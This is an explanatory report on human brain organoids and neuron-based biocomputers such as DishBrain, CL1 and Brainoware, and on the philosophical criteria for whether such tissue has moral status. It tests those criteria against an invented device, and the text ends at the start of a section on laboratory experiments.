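# The moral status of computers built with human brain organoids: who should decide, and on what basis, when no one knows what they are

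## What brain-cell computers are, and what their makers say they do not know

A biocomputer is a device in which living neurons exchange electrical signals with ordinary electronics to process information. Laboratories usually grow the neurons from human stem cells, either as a thin layer on a chip (a flat culture) or as a neural organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that reproduces some features of part of the developing brain. Teams in Australia, Switzerland and the United States now train such tissue on simple tasks. One company sells a desktop machine containing human neurons, and outside researchers can run experiments on living tissue over the internet.

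Whether this tissue has moral status is an open question. An entity has moral status if how people treat it matters for its own sake, and not only for the sake of others. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike wrecking a borrowed car, which wrongs the car's owner. Consciousness means having any subjective experience. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a being whose only experience was a dim glow that it did not mind either way would be conscious but not sentient. Scientists and journalists often use both words more loosely, and some disputes about biocomputers are partly about what the words mean. There is no accepted method for telling whether a piece of neural tissue in a dish is conscious or sentient.

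### How a skin cell becomes an organoid

Researchers once had to take human stem cells from embryos, under tight regulation. About twenty years ago, biologists learned to return adult cells to an immature state from which they can become any type of cell. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012. According to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, any laboratory could then make its own stem cells from a donor's skin. In 2013 Madeline Lancaster's team in Vienna described how to grow clumps of cells that organized themselves to resemble the cortex, the hippocampus and other brain regions.

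The procedure starts with skin or blood cells from a volunteer. A technician reprograms them into stem cells, gets them to form a small sphere, and embeds the sphere in a sticky gel that supports it as it grows. The technician can then leave the sphere alone, as Lancaster's team did, or feed it particular molecules at particular times over weeks or months to push it toward one kind of tissue, such as cortex or brainstem. Either way, the cells form the tissue themselves. They divide, turn into neurons and supporting cells, send branches to one another and begin to fire.

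Unlike the designer of a silicon chip, the maker of an organoid does not specify its circuit and cannot list every connection in it. The outcome can also surprise the people growing it. Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, once set out to make a cluster of nerve cells that relays signals to other tissues and got brainstem organoids instead.

Researchers can also join organoids, usually ones that model different brain regions, so that their cells connect and form an assembloid. In July 2025, Kathuria's group described one that combined a brainstem organoid with other kinds. It was about the size of a small blueberry, and she regards it as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain.

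### Electrodes and the closed loop

A microelectrode array, a plate studded with tiny metal contacts, connects the tissue to the computer. When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage change lasting milliseconds, called a spike. A nearby contact can record the spike, and can also deliver a pulse to stimulate the neurons around it. A flat culture lies directly along the contacts, but an organoid sits on top of them like a ball on a table, so a flat array records mostly from the underside. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points of view* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) lists meshes, needle-like probes and three-dimensional arrays among the tools engineers are developing to reach the rest.

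In a closed loop, the tissue's activity changes a real or simulated environment, and the tissue then receives the result as stimulation. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of such systems, treat DishBrain as the first clear example of learning-like adaptation in one. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, connected DishBrain to the video game Pong in 2022. One turn of the loop runs like this:

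1. The computer converts the position of the ball into electrical pulses, whose place on the array stands for where the ball is.
2. The array delivers the pulses, and the neurons respond by firing.
3. The array records spikes from regions that the experimenters chose in advance.
4. A fixed rule turns the pattern of spikes into a movement of the paddle.
5. The computer updates the game and sends the neurons the new position of the ball, together with a signal that depends on whether the paddle hit it.

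The signal in the last step is meant to train the neurons. They receive a regular burst at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second after a success, and slow pulses at random places for four seconds after a failure (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025, *Brain Organoid Computing*). New Atlas' *Computer chip with built-in human brain tissue gets military funding* explains that the designers relied on a tendency of small groups of neurons to make their surroundings more predictable. Scientists still dispute whether the results justified the word "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper.

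Closed loops are older than human organoids. Schottlender and colleagues trace them to the early 2000s, when researchers first used feedback to train networks of cortical cells in a dish and soon afterwards gave such networks external tasks. Commercially available equipment and a supply of human neurons are newer.

Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, told Syfy that the neurons "basically live in a virtual simulation where they see a ball". The engineering supports part of that description, because the cells receive pulses that depend on the ball, and their firing affects which pulses come next. The wiring does not establish whether anything in the dish sees.

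### Flat cultures and organoids

Much commentary treats DishBrain as an organoid, which it was not. The four systems that come up most often divide as follows.

| System | Builder | Tissue | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain | Cortical Labs | Flat culture, about 800,000 cells | Research prototype |
| CL1 | Cortical Labs | Flat culture | On sale, and over the cloud |
| Neuroplatform | FinalSpark | Organoids | Remote access for institutions |
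| Brainoware | Feng Guo's group, Indiana University | Organoids | University research system |

The CL1 is DishBrain's commercial successor. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that its neurons grow over 59 electrodes on a flat plate of metal and glass, inside a sealed chamber that regulates gas, temperature and waste. A single unit costs about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit for buyers who fill a rack. Cortical Labs began shipping the first 115 units in 2025. Published cell counts differ. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* gives about 200,000 for the culture that played the game Doom and "millions" for the machine itself.

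FinalSpark, a Swiss start-up, keeps its organoids in its laboratory and lets researchers elsewhere stimulate and record them. On its website, the company presents the "bioprocessor" as the next evolutionary leap for AI (FinalSpark, 2023). Its argument is mainly about energy use, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Brainoware differs from DishBrain in how it works as well as in its tissue. Zimmer (2025), writing in the New York Times, describes a 2023 experiment in which Guo's group turned recordings of spoken vowels into electrical signals, delivered them to an organoid, and trained a conventional computer to guess the vowel from the organoid's response. On that description, at least some of the learning took place in the conventional computer, and the system was an open loop, meaning that the computer's guess did not change what the organoid received next.

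Talavera and Ulmann nevertheless cite the Pong result as evidence of what brain organoids can do, and the Hindustan Times classes the CL1 as "organoid intelligence". In the headline *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026), "lab-grown brains" covers both work with the CL1 and millimeter-wide forebrain organoids that, when combined, processed Braille characters with up to 83 percent accuracy.

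Confusing organoids with thin layers of neurons distorts the moral argument. Some worries about organoids rest on their resemblance to a developing brain, and those worries apply much less to a thin layer. The best-known evidence of a cell culture adapting to a task comes from thin layers, so it does not show that an organoid would do the same.

### How an organoid compares with a brain

Kathuria's month-old organoids are about a millimeter across. According to Zimmer, the ones Paola Arlotta grows at Harvard are no bigger than peppercorns and contain up to two million cells, while Talavera and Ulmann say current organoids contain roughly 100,000 cells. An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 40,000 times as many as one of Arlotta's largest organoids would have even if every cell in it were a neuron. Still, one such organoid can contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain,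 so its size alone is not a reason to dismiss the moral question.

Organoids differ from brains most clearly in their structure. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids "don't have the right architecture", and compared them to a broom closet or stairwell that nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. The gaps that Hartung and colleagues list include the lack of organized cortical layers and of whole-brain connectivity. Fusing tissues partly addresses the lack of connectivity, but Kathuria's multi-region organoid still lacks full connections between its regions, The Medicine Maker reported.

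Organoids typically mimic only development before birth, but those in Arlotta's laboratory matured further. The Transmitter's *Organoids*, a page of summaries from a neuroscience news site, describes five-year-old tissue with postnatal features. Arlotta's group followed organoids for nearly six years. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* reports that many milestones arrived at the same pace as in a human brain, and that molecular measures of the cells' age matched their real age. ABC Color's *Organoides cerebrales que sobreviven casi 6 años abren la puerta a estudios* (2026) adds that the organoids kept producing electrical signals for at least two years. When the researchers moved old neurons into young organoids, the old cells continued developing from the stage they had reached.

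A second result from 2026, however, suggests that organoids do not develop the way brains do, at least in mice. Live Science's *Scientists just discovered a big limitation in lab-grown minibrains* reports that Simon Hippenmeyer's team in Austria found the right major cell types in mouse organoids, but produced in the wrong order, with some stem cells making neurons too early. The two findings may be compatible, because cells could age on schedule even in tissue that has assembled itself badly. Arlotta's group measured how human cells age, while Hippenmeyer's measured the order in which mouse stem cells produce different cell types.

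The survival record is also a poor guide to the tissue now in computers. Arlotta's oldest organoids had reached seven years by November 2025, but Talavera and Ulmann give a lifespan of about 100 days for organoids in a computing system, and Jacobs gives up to six months for the neurons in a CL1. If organoid cells develop on the human timetable, tissue that dies at 100 days does not develop past a fetal stage.

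The Transmitter's October 2026 feature *Human brain organoids come of age* lists three limitations that researchers are still working to overcome: immaturity, inconsistency and the lack of blood vessels. The lack of vessels limits how large organoids can practically grow, because oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding fluid. In a pea-sized organoid they do not reach the middle, where the cells die and leave a dark core. Some groups are building systems of tiny fluid channels to stand in for vessels. Researchers have made quicker progress on cell types, and can now include microglia (the brain's immune cells) and astrocytes (a kind of supporting cell) along with neurons.

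Inconsistency among organoids may be the most awkward problem in assessing their moral status. Arlotta and others have developed protocols that produce near-identical organoids, but laboratories use different protocols, and the neurobiologist Bennett Novitch described the field to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, as the "Wild West". In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a center for standardizing methods. Until such work succeeds, a finding about one batch of organoids, including that it shows no sign of experience, may not hold for the next.

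### What the makers say they have made

Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, described the cultures in New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers* as "a kind of different form of life" from an animal or a human. He suggested that neurons in a new architecture might have some of a brain's abilities without the conscious, emotional side, and thought it "very unlikely" that these systems would develop consciousness. The interview is undated, but it mentions military funding announced "earlier this year", which matches the grant in Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding* and places the interview in 2023.

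Kagan said in the interview that he did not want people to think science was running amok without regulation, and added that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". He was explaining why regulation has to wait. He did not say that he does not know what he has made or whether it feels anything, and it would be wrong to quote him as if he had.

He also said that science cannot yet explain what consciousness is and that nobody agrees on what the relevant words mean. His team had examined one proposed marker of consciousness, criticality, a state in which neural activity is on the border between order and chaos. The cultures showed it strongly during the game, and the team concluded that it was a poor marker. He thinks the first task is to find markers that work.

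Kagan also said that the cultures show no markers of consciousness, but if nobody has a marker that works, their absence is weak evidence. He presumably judged consciousness "very unlikely" because the cultures are small and simple. That is a reasonable basis for doubting that DishBrain is conscious, but a weaker one for doubting that whatever the company builds in ten years will be.

Cortical Labs has also described its product in very different ways. New Atlas quotes its claim that the neurons "grow, learn and adapt as we do", and notes that some of the company's advertising played up the idea of sentience. In an interview with the Sydney Opera House, the company said it had not named its DishBrain cultures because they were "just simple cell cultures", though it had named the incubators Agatha, Gertrude and Dorothy. Both descriptions deserve some skepticism because the company needs attention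 and public trust, and each description helps it get one of them.

Scientists who grow organoids for medical research tend to be blunter. Sergiu Pașca of Stanford told Zimmer in November 2025 that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He had in mind start-ups such as Biological Black Box, a Baltimore company that claims to be building "a new computing life form". Arlotta insists on the word "organoid" because, she says, the tissues are "no such thing" as brains. Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks trying to build AI from organoids is misguided because neurons evolved for specific biological jobs.

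These are mostly objections to hype about computing. They bear less on whether the tissue feels anything than they may seem to, because a tissue could have experiences, or lack them, however well it computes.

Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center who works with Guo, worries that a large array of organoids could develop some brain-like features that no one designed. Guo's group has built phone-sized devices that each hold about half a dozen organoids linked by wires, and it hopes to reach hundreds. Hyun told Zimmer that a large array is the most likely candidate for consciousness, if any such device is, and asked how anyone would know that it had crossed the threshold. He considers today's assembloids too simple to suffer, and says he would be more concerned about a system with memory and some continuity of experience. Hyun comes closer to plainly admitting ignorance than Kagan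 does in his interview, but he is a maker's collaborator and was talking about devices that do not exist yet.

### An invented device and two kinds of uncertainty

Because real systems are rudimentary and change quickly, this report uses an invented device as a fixed example. It consists of 100 linked cortical organoids of 50,000 cells each, in a closed loop with a computer. The device is learning a control task, and a company rents it out.

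The device has five million cells in total, compared with 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Its individual organoids are unremarkable, and most of its other features have some precedent. Guo's group links organoids, Cortical Labs runs flat cultures in a closed loop, and FinalSpark gives outsiders remote access. The device goes beyond current practice mainly in the number of organoids it links, which is what worries Hyun.

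The device stands alone on a shelf, unlike organoids inside animals. Pașca's group and others have transplanted human organoids into rodents, where they mature better than in a dish. Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* describes an experiment in which researchers reared mice with parts of the brain missing and filled the space with human tissue. The mouse has moral status with or without the graft, so the questions are whether the procedure harms the mouse and whether human tissue changes what people owe it. With the example device, it is unclear whether there is anyone to harm.

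That doubt has two parts. The first is factual uncertainty about the device's properties. No one knows whether any experience accompanies its activity or, if so, whether that experience can feel bad and whether it belongs to one subject or to a hundred separate ones. Better experiments could in principle reduce this uncertainty, though Kagan's trouble with criticality suggests this will be hard.

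Moral uncertainty means not knowing which properties confer moral status. Suppose researchers established that the device has faint experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Someone who thinks only sentience confers moral status would conclude that the company may treat the device like any other equipment. Someone who thinks consciousness is enough would disagree, and further electrode recordings would not show who was right.

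In his interview, Kagan makes a factual estimate that the cultures are very unlikely to become conscious. Within a few sentences, he also makes a moral judgment that, even if they did, testing on them might still be justified if it produced a cure for dementia, because people already experiment on conscious animals. His expertise in growing neurons gives that moral judgment no special authority.

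## Philosophical arguments: which properties could give such an entity moral status

Kagan said that testing on conscious cultures might still be acceptable because people already experiment on conscious animals. The comparison holds only if cultures and animals have moral status on the same grounds, and philosophers disagree about what those grounds are. The main candidates are the capacity to feel good or bad, experience of any kind, higher mental abilities, membership of the human species, the potential to become a person, and relations with people. Philosophers developed most of these criteria for animals, fetuses and patients with brain damage.

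Defenders of a candidate property often claim only that it is enough for moral status, leaving open whether other properties are too. Someone who thinks the example device has moral status therefore needs only one such property to make the case, while anyone who wants to show that the device lacks moral status has to deal with every candidate.

### Sentience

Yokoro (2023), in *Some Perspectives on Moral Status of Human Brain Organoids*, describes the argument from sentience as the prevailing view among a certain group of analytic ethicists. It runs as follows:

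1. A being that can feel pain or pleasure has interests, because its life can go better or worse from its own point of view.
2. A being with interests has some moral status.
3. So a neural organoid that can feel pain or pleasure has some moral status.

Nothing in the argument depends on what the sufferer consists of or how it came to exist.

The brain's lack of pain receptors does not rule out suffering in an organoid. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, points to phantom pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, though he concedes it may depend on once having had the limb. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, say an organoid might also suffer from sensory deprivation.

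Critics object that sentience is useless as a criterion because nobody can tell which organoids have it. Some of them would rely on observable behavior and interactions instead, a position called ethical behaviorism. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, reply with a distinction from the philosopher Leonard Dung between what gives an entity moral status and the evidence people use to ascribe it. An organoid with no means of behaving would fail a behavioral test even if it were in agony. This distinction defends sentience as a ground of moral status, but it doesn't help anyone tell which organoids are sentient.

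Yokoro notes that a consequentialist could accept experiments on a sentient organoid if the medical benefits outweighed its suffering. Researchers would still have to minimize that suffering, including when they dispose of the tissue.

### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

Yokoro also imagines an organoid that sees and smells a piece of chocolate without finding the experience pleasant or unpleasant. Such beings may be rare in nature, because natural selection tends to tie experience to feeling. But organoids did not evolve, and laboratories can grow one brain region without the others. Lavazza and Reichlin, however, find it hard to see how a subjective state could lack any positive or negative quality. The dispute is factual, but neither side currently has an experiment that would resolve it.

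Yokoro borrows an argument from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel to explain why such an organoid would have moral status. According to this argument, each conscious being has experiences that only it can have, so no one else is in a position to correct it about what is going on in its mind. A being with that authority deserves respect as an end in itself, so any conscious being has moral status.

The inference that an organoid has authority about its own experiences because they are private looks weak. Someone can be corrected about their own mind only if they have an opinion about it, and tissue that merely sees brown may have no opinions.

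Yokoro admits another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Andrew Lee. A world whose only inhabitants have a single unvarying experience of brightness is not obviously better than a world whose inhabitants experience nothing. Yokoro replies that moral status becomes harder to deny as experience grows richer and more varied. Many people would probably agree, but perhaps only because the rich experience they imagine includes enjoyment and distress.

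### Preferences, self-awareness and status by degrees

Some philosophers base moral status on desires rather than on feeling or experience. According to Yokoro, Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu hold that a being with desires about its own future has moral status because death would be bad for it, leaving those desires unfulfilled. Such desires depend on what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and guiding action. Access consciousness need not involve experience in the sense defined earlier, so an organoid that felt nothing could have moral status if its desires were sophisticated enough.

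Lavazza and Reichlin object that this view would give moral status to an ordinary computer with the right "cold" abilities. They also say it denies moral status to animals that suffer but cannot plan, and to people who have lost the ability to plan.

The first complaint applies to Yokoro's view, but the second does not, because Yokoro treats such desires as sufficient for moral status, not necessary. A defender can accept that a computer with real desires would have moral status and deny that today's computers have such desires, but must then explain how a desire differs from a setting in a program.

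Moral status could also be ranked by higher capacities such as self-awareness. Many people regard self-awareness as the most complex form of consciousness, according to *Human brain organoid code of conduct*, which raises the possibility of placing organoids below living humans on a "moral hierarchy", with different organoids at different points. Some scientists doubt that an organoid could ever become self-aware without stimulation, language or a social environment. The example device has stimulation but no language or social environment.

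Boyd and Lipshitz offer a broader list for entities that are not ordinary persons. They name four qualities that ground moral status, which in rough terms are:

- an evaluative stance, meaning that things matter to the entity as good or bad, in ways that can go beyond physical pain;
- self-directedness, or some awareness of or concern for itself;
- agency, the ability to act on aims of its own;
- other-directedness, an orientation toward others that need not take the form of communication.

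They leave reasoning off the list because ordinary computers and simple flat cultures can solve problems too, and computers presumably have no moral status. For the same reason, the four qualities count only where there is subjective experience. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature, a laptop monitors its own battery, a chess program selects moves, and an automatic door responds to people. Each has a mechanical counterpart of one of the qualities, but switching it off wrongs nobody, because it has no subjective experience and nothing matters to it.

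The example device's progress on its control task is therefore poor evidence of moral status. The device would have agency in the relevant sense only if its outputs expressed aims that it experiences as its own. Boyd and Lipshitz conclude that it is too soon to attribute any moral status to organoids, though they allow that this could change.

### Degrees of consciousness and degrees of protection

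Doctors commonly speak of levels of consciousness, with coma near the bottom and full wakefulness at the top. If a higher level gave an entity higher moral status, and higher status brought stronger protection in research, an ethics committee could decide how to treat an organoid by measuring its level of consciousness. The perturbational complexity index is already a candidate measure for patients. It is a number between zero and one that researchers calculate from the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse.

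In *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* (2023), Kreitmair argues that consciousness has no degrees, because there either is something it is like to be in a given state or there is not. Waking slowly may feel like becoming more conscious, but she thinks only the content of the experience changes, becoming clearer or more varied. Similarly, a sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person without being more conscious. She therefore rejects using degrees of consciousness to assign degrees of moral status and, through them, levels of research protection.

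Kreitmair proposes that the content of experience matters instead. One entity might be able to experience only light or dark, while another has a thousand possible experiences, and neither exhibits any behavior. She thinks that both have some moral status and that the death of the second would be the greater loss. She is less sure that unpleasant experiences always deserve special weight. If an entity had no sense of anything continuing through time, it is unclear to her that a bad feeling would matter more than an experience of blue.

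*Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar focus by proposing that, as a precaution, we proceed as if organoids were conscious and ask what kinds of experience they could have.

Learning what an organoid experiences would be much harder than measuring its complexity index, which reduces brain activity to one number. Other theories of consciousness may predict which regions are active, but Kreitmair doubts that any of them would reveal exactly what the tissue experiences.

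Behavior would not help either. Researchers have already connected organoids to mouse spinal cords and made nearby muscle contract, but Kreitmair compares an organoid that behaved to a visiting alien whose gestures nobody can interpret. The example device's behavior would be even harder to interpret, because engineers chose the rule that turns its spikes into movements, and a different rule would turn the same spikes into different "behavior".

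Unlike Kreitmair, Lavazza assumes that some features of consciousness emerge by degrees, and he expects an organoid's moral value to rise with its awareness. The disagreement may matter less than it appears to, because Kreitmair also thinks moral status rises with the number and complexity of the experiences an entity can have. The complexity index is low when tissue responds in a stereotyped way and high when many connected areas respond differently, so it might roughly indicate how varied an organoid's experience could be, if the organoid is conscious at all.

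Her conclusion that protections must rest on something besides consciousness also seems too strong. She holds that consciousness is enough for some moral status, so proof that the example device was conscious would change what its owners could permissibly do to it, even if nobody could say whether it ranked above or below a mouse. Her argument is stronger against fine-grained ranking than against a basic distinction between conscious and unconscious tissue.

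### Human origin and the human "we"

A liver organoid consists of living human cells, and hardly anyone thinks it has moral status. Kreitmair observes that the ethical debate about most such organoids is entirely about where the cells came from, especially whether the donor consented. Hartung and colleagues likewise hold that having human neurons does not by itself confer moral status. Philosophers who think human origin matters therefore combine it with another property.

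Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. Lavazza combines this principle with sentience, extending it to conscious organoids on the basis that avoiding unnecessary pain is a moral imperative. He concludes that growing conscious organoids to study consciousness would probably be wrong, even though the research could help patients.

One problem with this extension is that Kant's principle protects rational agents, and an organoid in pain need not be one. If the capacity for pain is enough, the principle also covers laboratory mice and would forbid far more than organoid research. Excluding the mice because they lack human origin would require a reason why origin matters. Lavazza acknowledges that critics regard the biological criterion as discriminatory toward other species, and he relies mainly on sentience in his discussion of moral status.

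Yokoro, by contrast, argues that an organoid could have moral status with no consciousness of any kind:

1. Patients in a persistent vegetative state have moral status, even on the assumption that they experience nothing.
2. They have it because they belong to the human "we", which is morally like a family.
3. Each member of this "we" is a living human animal, and a human animal could survive as nothing more than a brain.
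4. A future organoid that sustained its own life could be a human animal of that sort.
5. So such an organoid could have moral status without consciousness.

The comparison with a family comes from the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Yokoro adds that moral obligations can depend on who is acting. For example, a mother may rescue her own drowning child before rescuing a stranger. The third premise is a form of animalism, the theory that people are essentially biological organisms and not minds. The animalist Peter van Inwagen holds that a severed head kept supplied with blood would still be a living organism, because the brain directs the processes that keep a human being alive.

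Jeff McMahan would reject the argument's second premise. He thinks people should treat unconscious patients well out of respect for the relatives who love them, and he compares favoring humans as such to a pernicious nationalism. Yokoro replies that belonging to the "we" adds to an organoid's status without lowering anyone else's, so a chimpanzee could still rank above an unconscious organoid. This answers much of the objection, but it does not show what to do when interests conflict, and Yokoro leaves open whether one should rescue an unconscious human organoid or a conscious robot.

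The other weak point is that family membership is a relation, whereas moral status is supposed to belong to an entity in its own right. Yokoro answers that some relations depend only on what the related things are like. Whether Claire is taller than Michael, for example, depends only on their heights. Likewise, if an organoid and a person are both human animals, their kinship follows from what they are. This answer is coherent, but it means the organoid matters only in relation to humans, which may be less than most people mean by mattering for one's own sake.

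Even if Yokoro is right, the example device probably does not qualify. On the animalist view, an entity can still qualify after the parts of its brain that handle reasoning and memory fail, as long as the brain still regulates bodily functions. But the device consists entirely of cortical tissue, with no brainstem and no bodily functions to regulate, and an incubator keeps it alive. Assembloids like Kathuria's, which include brainstem tissue, might come closer to qualifying.

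### The potential to become a person

Many people object to destroying human embryos because they think that a being already developing toward personhood has a claim to protection now, and that an embryo is such a being from the start. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025), in *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, ask which research material each view of moral status would favor, without trying to settle whether this argument is right.

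The argument from potential favors research on organoids over research on embryos, because an embryo can develop into a conscious person and an organoid has nowhere near the same potential. If only present capacities count, the preference may reverse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues judge consciousness unlikely before the 24th week of gestation, so for a long period embryonic neural tissue is better organized than an organoid but very probably feels nothing. Organoids have no comparable timetable, and doubt about whether they feel anything increases as they become more complex. Someone who cares only about present capacities could therefore be more comfortable with research on a four-week embryo than with the example device.

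Porsdam Mann and colleagues also expect people who base moral status on species membership to prefer organoids. By Yokoro's argument, this may not always hold, because an organoid that counted as a human animal would also belong to the species. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that believing embryos have moral status could raise similar concerns about organoids as they become more sophisticated.

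The usual objection to basing moral status on potential is that too many things would qualify. Skin cells have potential too, since laboratories can reprogram them, yet nobody considers losing them a moral loss. Defenders reply that an embryo directs its own development if nothing interrupts it, whereas a skin cell becomes something else only when a technician transforms it. By this standard, organoids are not potential persons, since none will grow into a person if left alone.

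Brain organoids may still be potentially sentient. If cortical tissue becomes sentient at some point as it matures, the same tissue at an earlier stage would already have that potential. How much this matters morally depends on why potential matters at all, and most of the embryo debate is about the potential to become a person, not the potential to suffer.

### Relations with people, and concern without moral status

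On a relational view, an entity has moral status because of how it takes part in others' lives, or because it can relate to them positively. An organoid sealed in an incubator would therefore have little or no moral status. Yokoro finds this hard to accept and gives the example of a person's brain kept alive outside the body. Yokoro thinks that person would still matter morally despite losing the ability to interact.

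A further problem is that if relations were enough for moral status, a designer could create or remove that status by changing the interface. The owner of the example device could add a screen and a friendly voice, and customers might grow attached to it within a week, although the tissue would not have changed.

Lavazza and Reichlin assign relations a more modest role. They say an entity raises moral concern when people may not dispose of it as freely as they may crumble a stone or tear up a book they own. Sentience would be one reason for such concern, but they give others that would apply even to an organoid that felt nothing.

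Lavazza and Reichlin compare the use of organoids to a hypothetical case in which scientists gestate human fetuses in artificial wombs purely for research. They think this would be troubling even if no child ever resulted, because moving an intimate human process into a machine encourages people to regard human life as material to manipulate. They fear that treating organoids as mere tools could have the same effect and spread to the treatment of embryos and fetuses. They support this prediction about human attitudes by analogy, without evidence that people who work with organoids become more callous.

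Lavazza and Reichlin's other reason, which applies directly to biocomputers, is that people may be disturbed to know that a device they use contains a "mini-brain" grown from a donor's cells. They compare this to laboratory-grown human meat, which most people would refuse to eat even though it would harm no one. They see no need to force people to overcome such reactions.

They do not think the human cells make the device wrong in itself. They think appeals to human dignity are easy to overcome, since a laboratory could edit the cells' DNA until it matched no one who had ever lived. The strongest argument they find is the moral sensitivity of users, though they accept that habit might eventually weaken it.

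These are reasons for care, but they do not give the device moral status. They protect embryos, fetuses, donors and customers. If customers stopped minding, one of the reasons would disappear, but a sentient device would still have the same claim on them.

### Where the subject is, and how many there are

Most of these arguments concern "an organoid", but in the example device the candidate for moral status could be each organoid, all the tissue together, or the tissue and its software. Lavazza and Reichlin discuss hybrids of carbon and silicon mainly for their effect on people, while Kreitmair and Yokoro consider organoids individually. The answers that follow are inferences from their premises and from the theories of consciousness that Lavazza reviews.

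Lavazza distinguishes theories in which the outside world is an accessory to consciousness from those in which it is an essential ingredient. Two well-known theories treat it as an accessory. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole while remaining internally varied, and global workspace theory ties it to the sharing of information across the brain. On either theory, the control task might shape what the tissue experiences, but the tissue's consciousness would not depend on it, and the software would not be part of the conscious subject.

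The computer has a larger role in temporo-spatial theory, which holds that consciousness requires a relation to the world. On that theory, an isolated organoid could not be conscious, but a closed loop with the computer might supply the missing relation. Even then, the subject could need the software without the software being part of it, just as a diver needs an air tank to stay conscious but the tank has no moral status.

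On two views, the electronics could be part of the subject rather than just equipment that supports it. Integrated information theory does not require a brain, or even living matter, so the electronics would belong to the subject if they and the tissue formed a sufficiently integrated whole. On the desire-based view, what matters is what information the system holds and how it uses it, and a hybrid such as Brainoware may hold some of that information in ordinary computer memory. If a future device stored its goals and memories this way, erasing a file could harm it without affecting its neurons.

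The number of subjects in the device also depends on the theory of consciousness. According to Kreitmair's summary of integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if the whole carries more information than its parts, and the conscious states are those in which this surplus is greatest. The hundred organoids might therefore each be a separate subject if they influence one another only weakly, but strong enough links could make them a single subject.

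Global workspace theory suggests that an array of organoids contains either one conscious subject or none. Lavazza notes that the theory requires long-range connections, which tissue a few millimeters across has no room for, so consciousness in a single organoid is extremely unlikely. An array has room for such connections, but it is uncertain whether wires could function as nerve fibers do.

Animalists would count living organisms. Wiring two organisms together does not turn them into one, so the device could contain up to a hundred, though for the reasons given above it probably contains none.

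The number of subjects in the device matters in practice. Kreitmair reports that Koplin and Savulescu recommend using as few conscious organoids as possible, but researchers could not follow that rule without knowing whether the device counts as one subject or a hundred. If the links between organoids make them a single subject, disconnecting them might end that subject's existence even if every cell survived. On Kreitmair's view, a subject with a thousand possible experiences has higher moral status than a subject with two, but she does not say how to compare one subject capable of many experiences with a hundred subjects capable of only a few.

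### The example device under each criterion

The table applies each ground to the example device.

| Ground | What one would need to know | What follows if it is unknown | Could experiments settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Whether any state of the device feels good or bad | No one can say whether training or disposal harms it | Only with a reliable marker of feeling |
| Consciousness without feeling | Whether it has any experience, and whether bare experience matters | Proof that it cannot suffer would not be enough to deny it moral status | The existence of experience perhaps, its moral weight no |
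| Variety of experience (Kreitmair) | How many experiences it can have, and how complex they are | No one can rank it against a mouse or another organoid | Kreitmair thinks this unlikely |
| Desires about the future | Whether it represents its own future and wants anything from it | Shutting it down might frustrate a desire, though success at the task is no sign of one | In part, by looking for memory and planning |
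| Boyd and Lipshitz's four qualities | Whether it has any of them as part of conscious experience | Its skill at the task establishes nothing | In part, by adapting studies of animals |
| Membership of the human "we" (Yokoro) | Whether any part of it is a living human organism, and whether membership matters | Absence of consciousness would not be enough to deny it moral status | The biology largely, the moral premise no |
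| Potential | What the tissue would become if it went on developing | Little for personhood, which is already out of reach; more for sentience | Largely, except for the onset of sentience |
| Relations with people | Who interacts with it, and in what way | Its status would vary from one customer to another | The relations yes, their moral weight no |

Potential personhood is the easiest ground to assess, because biologists already know that cortical organoids do not grow into people. Yokoro's criterion also has a large biological component, since researchers could find out whether an organoid regulates anything resembling a life of its own. Present cortical tissue almost certainly does not. Someone who accepts only these two grounds can already conclude that the device has no moral status.

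Experiments could partly test for desires and for Boyd and Lipshitz's four qualities. Boyd and Lipshitz think researchers could adapt methods for studying the dimensions of consciousness in animals. They also think such studies are necessary for any empirical evidence that an organoid has morally significant consciousness. If a device failed every such test, there would be little reason to think it had these qualities, but passing would not settle whether it experienced anything.

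The grounds for moral status that depend most directly on experience are the hardest to test, and they include sentience, the most widely accepted ground. Experiments could at least narrow down how many subjects of experience there might be. Researchers could cut the links between the organoids and measure how much each one's activity changes. If it hardly changed, the case for a single subject spread across the array would be weak on any theory that requires a subject's parts to work together.

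## Laboratory experiments: what the cultures have been shown to do

To show that a biocomputer learns, researchers have to show that its performance improves because of the feedback it receives, and that the living cells are responsible for the improvement, since many of these systems also contain software that learns. The experiments published since 2022 vary widely in how well they do this.

### DishBrain and the game of Pong

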